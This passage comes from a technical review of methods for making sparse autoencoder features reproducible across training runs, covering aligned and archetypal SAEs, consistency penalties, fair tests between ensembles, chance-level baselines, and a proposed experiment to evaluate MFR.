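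Brzozowski and Chung tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, mostly with 50 million training tokens. Aligned SAEs reconstructed better than standard ReLU SAEs at every sparsity level and dictionary size they tried. They also had almost no dead latents, whereas about 20% were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. Aligned SAEs from different seeds were more similar to each other than standard ones were. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and *k* = 20, the gap appeared early in training and kept widening. The paper plots the gains in reconstruction and similarity but doesn't give numbers for them.

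Some of the gain in similarity could come from having fewer dead latents. If 20% of latents are dead and have an average cosine of 0.1 with their nearest counterparts, while the rest average 0.7, the overall average is 0.58. Bringing the dead latents up to the level of the others would raise it to 0.70, even if the others hadn't changed. Comparing only active latents would separate this effect from greater similarity among the active latents themselves.

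The SAEs of Marks and colleagues have a stricter version of this link, because their tied weights make the encoder and decoder directions identical. Brzozowski and Chung found that tying the weights reduces the number of dead latents but worsens reconstruction. Tied weights may therefore have worsened reconstruction for both the MFR SAEs and their baselines on GPT-2. Nobody has compared MFR directly with aligned training.

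### Are archetypal SAEs stable, or do they just start in the same place?

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts where decoder directions can point. In a standard SAE, a direction can end up anywhere, including in regions with no data. In an archetypal SAE, each decoder vector must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Using every data point would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with *k*-means. A relaxed version lets each vector move a small distance away from its weighted average.

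On DINOv2, one of the image models tested, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.542 for TopK SAEs and 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal version. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.5% and 89.3%. Taken alone, this is a large gain in agreement with almost no loss in reconstruction.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the agreement between archetypal runs to their starting point. In the published code, each decoder vector starts at a cluster centre, and the centres are the same in every run, so the decoders are identical before training. Only the encoder weights and the order of the data vary between these runs. The TopK SAEs in the comparison start from different random weights.

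To separate the constraint from the starting point, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its initial decoder. They measured the average cosine distance between matched directions (1 minus the cosine, so lower means more agreement) and the share of variance explained:

| | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
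|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the same initialisation, the ordinary SAE agreed more closely across runs than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. Without its constraint, the archetypal SAE gave the same figures as the ordinary one, as expected, because the two are then the same model.

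They also ran the reverse test on Pythia-160M, giving archetypal SAEs different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest counterpart had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it had fallen to 0.17. The constraint made the runs converge more slowly in this setting.

A second objection is that if all activations share a large average vector, every cluster centre points roughly in that direction, so any two centres look similar by cosine. The average cosine between centres was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia-160M, and it fell to about zero after the mean was subtracted. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

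The tests behind this criticism were limited. The DINOv2 test used only images of rabbits, the language test used one layer of one small model, and neither included a search for better settings. Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet, about 1.28 million images. They also have evidence that doesn't rely on agreement between runs. They made collages from known objects and measured how well the best single latent could tell whether an object was present. Archetypal SAEs reached 95–96% accuracy and TopK SAEs 81–83%. *K*-means clusters alone reached 76–77%, so the starting point by itself can't explain the result.

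A shared start also has a practical benefit, since it gives researchers similar dictionaries each time. But the agreement then isn't evidence that the latents are real, because the shared start already makes the runs likely to agree. Computing the cluster centres separately for each run, from different samples of the data, would be a better test of whether the latents are real.

Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because they take convergence from different starting points as evidence that the runs learned something from the data. The plot can show when runs are similar because they started that way. However, MFR's agreement penalty could also make its SAEs converge, and the plot would not distinguish this from convergence caused by the data.

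### A penalty across inputs

An agreement penalty can't correct an error that the loss favours in every run, such as absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, try to change what the loss favours. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, compares how latents within one SAE behave across the inputs in a batch. For each latent *i* it finds the latent *j*(*i*) with the most similar decoder direction, and adds the penalty

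$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2 \left(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2 + \|\mathbf{z}_{j(i)}\|_2\right),$$

where *m* is the number of latents, $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists the activations of latent *i* on every input in the batch, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a feature has strength 3 on one input and 4 on another. If one latent represents it both times, the length of its activation list is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If two latents with the same direction each activate on one of the inputs, the lengths are 3 and 4, which add up to 7. An L1 penalty would be 7 in both cases, so unlike the new penalty, it doesn't discourage this kind of splitting.

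On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with this penalty showed less feature splitting and absorption than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Reconstruction quality held steady at penalty strengths up to λ = 5 but got worse at λ = 10. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with five seeds to check that these scores were consistent, but did not measure whether the SAEs learned the same latents.

Like MFR, their method needs the cosine between every pair of latents. With 65,536 latents, they compute the cosines in blocks and apply the penalty only every fifth step, and they report negligible overhead.

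### The methods side by side

The measured gains in this table aren't on a common scale, because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and definitions of agreement.

| Method | What it penalises or combines | SAEs trained | Measured gain | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFR | Penalises differences between the SAEs' directions | 2 or 5 | Removed a small cluster of spurious latents in synthetic data | GPT-2 Small: loss from 17.5% lower to 8.6% higher, depending on *k* |
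| Naive bagging | Averages the reconstructions | 8 | Pythia-160M: stability from 0.68 to 0.73, through a wider search | Variance explained from 90.6% to 92.9% |
| Boosting | Adds SAEs that each fit the remaining error | 8 | Pythia-70M: share of the bias gap closed from 2.2% to 3.8% | Pythia-160M: variance explained from 90.6% to 99.8% |
| L2 weight penalty | Penalises large weights | 1 | Pythia-70M: shared latents from under 2% to about 35% of survivors, with about 90% of latents lost | Often among the best trade-offs, no figure given |
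| Aligned training | Fixes the inner product of encoder and decoder directions at 1 | 1 | More similar across seeds and almost no dead latents | Better than standard ReLU SAEs at all sparsity levels tested, no figure given |
| Archetypal SAE | Restricts decoder vectors to averages of data points, plus a small offset | 1 | DINOv2: average cosine from 0.54 to 0.93, with a shared start | Almost unchanged in the original study, worse in the replication |
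| Cross-sample consistency | Penalises similar latents that share a feature across inputs | 1 | Less splitting and absorption, agreement between seeds not measured | Unchanged up to λ = 5 |

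## How can a penalised ensemble be tested fairly?

Once agreement is part of the loss, a match between two SAEs from the same ensemble is weak evidence that a latent is real, because the penalty makes spurious latents recur too. In the earlier example with even odds, real latents recurred 80% of the time and spurious ones 10%, so a match raised the probability that a latent is real to 89%. If the penalty raises these rates to 98% and 90%, a match raises that probability to only 52%.

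Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure of SAE quality, alongside reconstruction. If the compared runs came from the same MFR ensemble, they would score well on this measure whatever they had learned.

### Comparing separate ensembles

A fair test is to train two or more ensembles separately, with no penalty between them, and compare SAEs from different ensembles.

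In the earlier two-dimensional example with *k* = 2, every pair of perpendicular directions reconstructs the data perfectly. Suppose each SAE starts with such a pair at a random orientation. Without a penalty, nothing moves the directions, and the average absolute cosine between nearest directions in two SAEs is 0.90. The penalty raises this to 1 within an ensemble. But each ensemble converges to its own orientation, so the average between ensembles is still 0.90 and the result is no more reproducible than it was without the penalty.

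Now suppose that the data favours one direction and each independent run misses it by an angle $\delta$. In a high-dimensional space, the errors of different runs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so latents from two runs have a cosine of $\cos^2\delta$, or 0.75 for $\delta$ = 30°. If the penalty makes the *N* SAEs in an ensemble settle on their average direction, some of the error cancels, and the cosine between two separate ensembles is

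$$\frac{N\cos^2\delta}{N\cos^2\delta + \sin^2\delta}.$$

The cosine between ensembles is 0.86 with two SAEs per ensemble and 0.94 with five, so the larger ensembles give more reproducible results. Their results are also more accurate if the direction the loss favours is an input feature. If that direction is a mixture of features, the latents have moved closer to the mixture, and the cosine rises just as much. Comparing ensembles therefore solves the problem of independence, but detecting an error common to all runs still requires data with known features.

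Separate ensembles should differ in both their initial weights and the order of their training data. Brzozowski and Chung point out that earlier studies of SAE stability varied only one of the two. They also recommend plotting distance over training. This plot is more informative between separate ensembles than within one, because no penalty makes separate ensembles converge on each other.

### How much agreement is chance?

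A cosine between nearest neighbours means little without its chance level. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of *h* such cosines is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln h}{d}}.$$

This gives 0.22 for the synthetic data of Marks and colleagues (*h* = 512, *d* = 256) and 0.14 for their GPT-2 SAEs (*h* = 3,072, *d* = 768). The formula slightly overestimates the averages, which are closer to the 0.19 and 0.13 given earlier. For an actual test, one can easily generate pairs of random dictionaries and compute their score. Each score needs its own chance level, because taking absolute cosines raises it and one-to-one matching lowers it.

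*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calibrates every stability score in this way. When training used limited compute and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the chance level. At a chance level of 0.13, that would be a score of at most 0.132. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind. The study recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder similarity relative to chance, agreement in activations on new data, and a check against known features or a practical task together.

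Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* shows more clearly how long training has to last. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data), but the MMCS between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. That was 2.44 times the chance level, so chance was about 0.30. Such ratios are hard to compare across models. With chance at 0.30, even perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance, while Liu's SAEs on the wider Pythia-410M reached 4.3–4.7 times chance. Rescaling the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 avoids this limit, and turns the 0.73 into about 0.61.

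Liu also tried reinitialising dead latents during training. The MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without this step. MFR restarts whole SAEs rather than single latents, so it may not produce the same jump. A test of MFR should still measure agreement throughout training and not stop at an early peak.

Random directions are a lenient comparison if the activations have a large mean, so the mean should be subtracted before training. A stricter comparison is to train SAEs on Gaussian random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. These vectors contain no sparse features, so any agreement between separate ensembles trained on them must come from the covariance or the training procedure. MFR should produce clearly more agreement between ensembles on real activations than on these vectors.

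Error bars should come from resampling whole ensembles. Five ensembles of two SAEs give 40 pairs of SAEs from different ensembles, but only five independent training runs, so treating the pairs as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

### Do matching latents have the same effect?

Two latents can have the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents do the same thing in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test works as follows:

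1. Match the latents of two independently trained SAEs one to one by their decoder directions.
2. Ablate a latent in the first SAE, meaning subtract its contribution from the image model's activations, run the remaining layers and record the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the model's output.
3. Do the same with the matched latent in the second SAE and record the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$.
4. Compute the output error

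$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}$$

over a set of new images. The pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25.

A matched latent whose ablation has exactly the right effect at half the size would just pass. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting:

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
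|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but 41% of the pairs above that cut-off failed in the first setting, 21% in the second and 11% in the third. Counting latents as shared based on their directions therefore overstates how many are interchangeable. Splitting explains few of the failures, since replacing a single match with a weighted combination of latents from the second SAE raised the number of passes in the third setting only from 1,790 to 1,852.

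Pairs very rarely passed by chance. No pair passed when the second SAE had fixed random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. With SAEs trained on Gaussian vectors, one pair in 5,120 passed.

These were independently trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, on image models, so the pass rates may not apply to MFR. The test matters for MFR because MFR's penalty compares only weights. Tied weights also make the usual rule for shared latents less strict, because matching the encoder directions then also matches the decoder directions. Suppose two SAEs have an identical latent, but one SAE has a smaller *k*, so the latent is in the top *k* on only half of the tokens where the other SAE uses it. If the latent has the same strength each time, half of the squared contribution is missing. Comparing the contributions directly, instead of the changes in output, gives an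 error of 0.5, twice the limit, although the cosine is 1.

That comparison of contributions is also a fast way to screen pairs, because it doesn't require running the later layers. It gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At DINOv2's layer 6, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. Researchers can therefore screen every pair and run the full test on a sample.

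### A proposed experiment

On synthetic data, Marks and colleagues compared restarts alone with full MFR, but they reported no result for the penalty alone. On GPT-2 Small they compared MFR only with a baseline, and they didn't compare separately trained ensembles on either. The following design would fill these gaps. It has four arms:

| | No restarts | Restarts |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | Baseline | Restarts only |
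| **Penalty** | Penalty only | Full MFR |

Each arm would have five ensembles of two SAEs, all with the same *k*, number of latents and learning rate. Using one *k* removes the differences in sparsity that complicate the GPT-2 results. In the arms without a penalty, the SAEs are independent, and pairing them only keeps the numbers equal across arms.

The two penalty arms would use several penalty strengths $\alpha$, for example 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the initial reconstruction loss. Each value gives a point on a curve of agreement against reconstruction, which is more informative than a single setting. Selecting $\alpha$ on some seeds and reporting results on others would avoid favouring a value that did well by chance.

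**Known features.** The synthetic data should have correlated features with widely varying frequencies, like the larger benchmarks described earlier. Covering all arms and values of $\alpha$ would require 100 SAEs. With 512 latents each, they would take about ten hours to train on one GPU at the speed that Marks and colleagues report. The experiment should ideally be repeated with *k* set to half the number of active features, the same number and twice the number, because if the penalty reinforces mixtures, the damage should be greatest when *k* is too small.

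**Language-model activations.** GPT-2 Small is the obvious choice, with 3,072 latents at the layer that Marks and colleagues used. Their 2 million training tokens are far too few, since Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of latents matching a longer run was still rising at 50 million. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a better guide to scale. It trains SAEs with three seeds on 500 million tokens from GPT-2 Small and on up to a billion from Pythia-70M, with measurements at six points during training. Four arms with one value of $\alpha$ would need 40 SAEs. Training each on 500 million tokens would take about 2,000 hours in total at the speed of the original experiment, though larger batches and a newer GPU would shorten this considerably.

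**Inactive latents.** All GPT-2 arms should use the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, so that MFR has to improve on a baseline with few inactive latents. This loss might leave too few inactive latents to trigger any SAE restarts, so the synthetic arms should run both with and without it.

A penalised ensemble should be compared with baselines that use the same amount of compute. With 3,072 latents and a batch of 4,096, comparing the directions adds about 19% to the compute for the forward passes, so two penalised SAEs need about 2.4 times as many multiplications as one ordinary SAE. One baseline could train a single SAE for 2.4 times as long, because longer training alone makes SAEs more reproducible. Another would train two SAEs independently and average their matching latents afterwards, as Conjecture suggested in 2022, then train briefly to let the weights adjust. If this did as well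 as MFR, the penalty during training would be unnecessary.

On synthetic data, the main measure should be recovery of the input features under one-to-one matching, with separate figures for rare features and for how accurately latents activate. The evaluation should also count latents that match across ensembles but don't match any input feature, because their agreement wrongly suggests that they are features of the data. On GPT-2, the main measures would be the share of latents that match between ensembles, the share of these matched latents that pass Li's test, and the spliced cross-entropy.

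Several popular measures would be less useful. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored slightly lower than trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Measures that barely separate trained SAEs from partly random ones are unlikely to detect the effect of a penalty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using two other measures, spurious-correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation (how precisely one can disrupt a chosen concept by removing latents). Gadgil and colleagues used both to evaluate their ensembles.

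### Which results would count for or against MFR?

If the penalty works as intended on its own terms, agreement within each ensemble will rise in every case. The other two measures decide what that means:

| Agreement between ensembles | Recovery of known features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Each ensemble settles on its own arbitrary directions |
| Higher | Higher | The penalty helps SAEs find input features |
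| Higher | Unchanged or lower | The penalty reinforces errors that the loss favours in every run |

The evidence for MFR would be strongest if full MFR recovered more features than restarts alone, and the penalty alone recovered more than the baseline, including among rare features. The gain should also hold at equal compute. On GPT-2, more latents should match between separate ensembles and pass Li's test, without a noticeable increase in spliced cross-entropy.

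Without the synthetic results, the GPT-2 results couldn't show that the latents are features in the data. If every ensemble learned the same mixture of two features, the mixed latents would match across ensembles and have the same effect when ablated, so they would pass both tests.

If restarts alone did as well as full MFR, the penalty and the second SAE would be unnecessary. If MFR beat the ordinary baseline but not the one trained for longer, the extra compute would explain the gain. The strongest evidence against the penalty would be that, as $\alpha$ rose, agreement between ensembles increased but recovery of rare features fell.

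It would help to decide before training how large a gain would be meaningful, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of features with a matching latent. Li similarly chose the limit of 0.25 before measuring the three settings, and *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* used preregistered definitions of recovery and 20 sets of initial weights in each of its ten settings.
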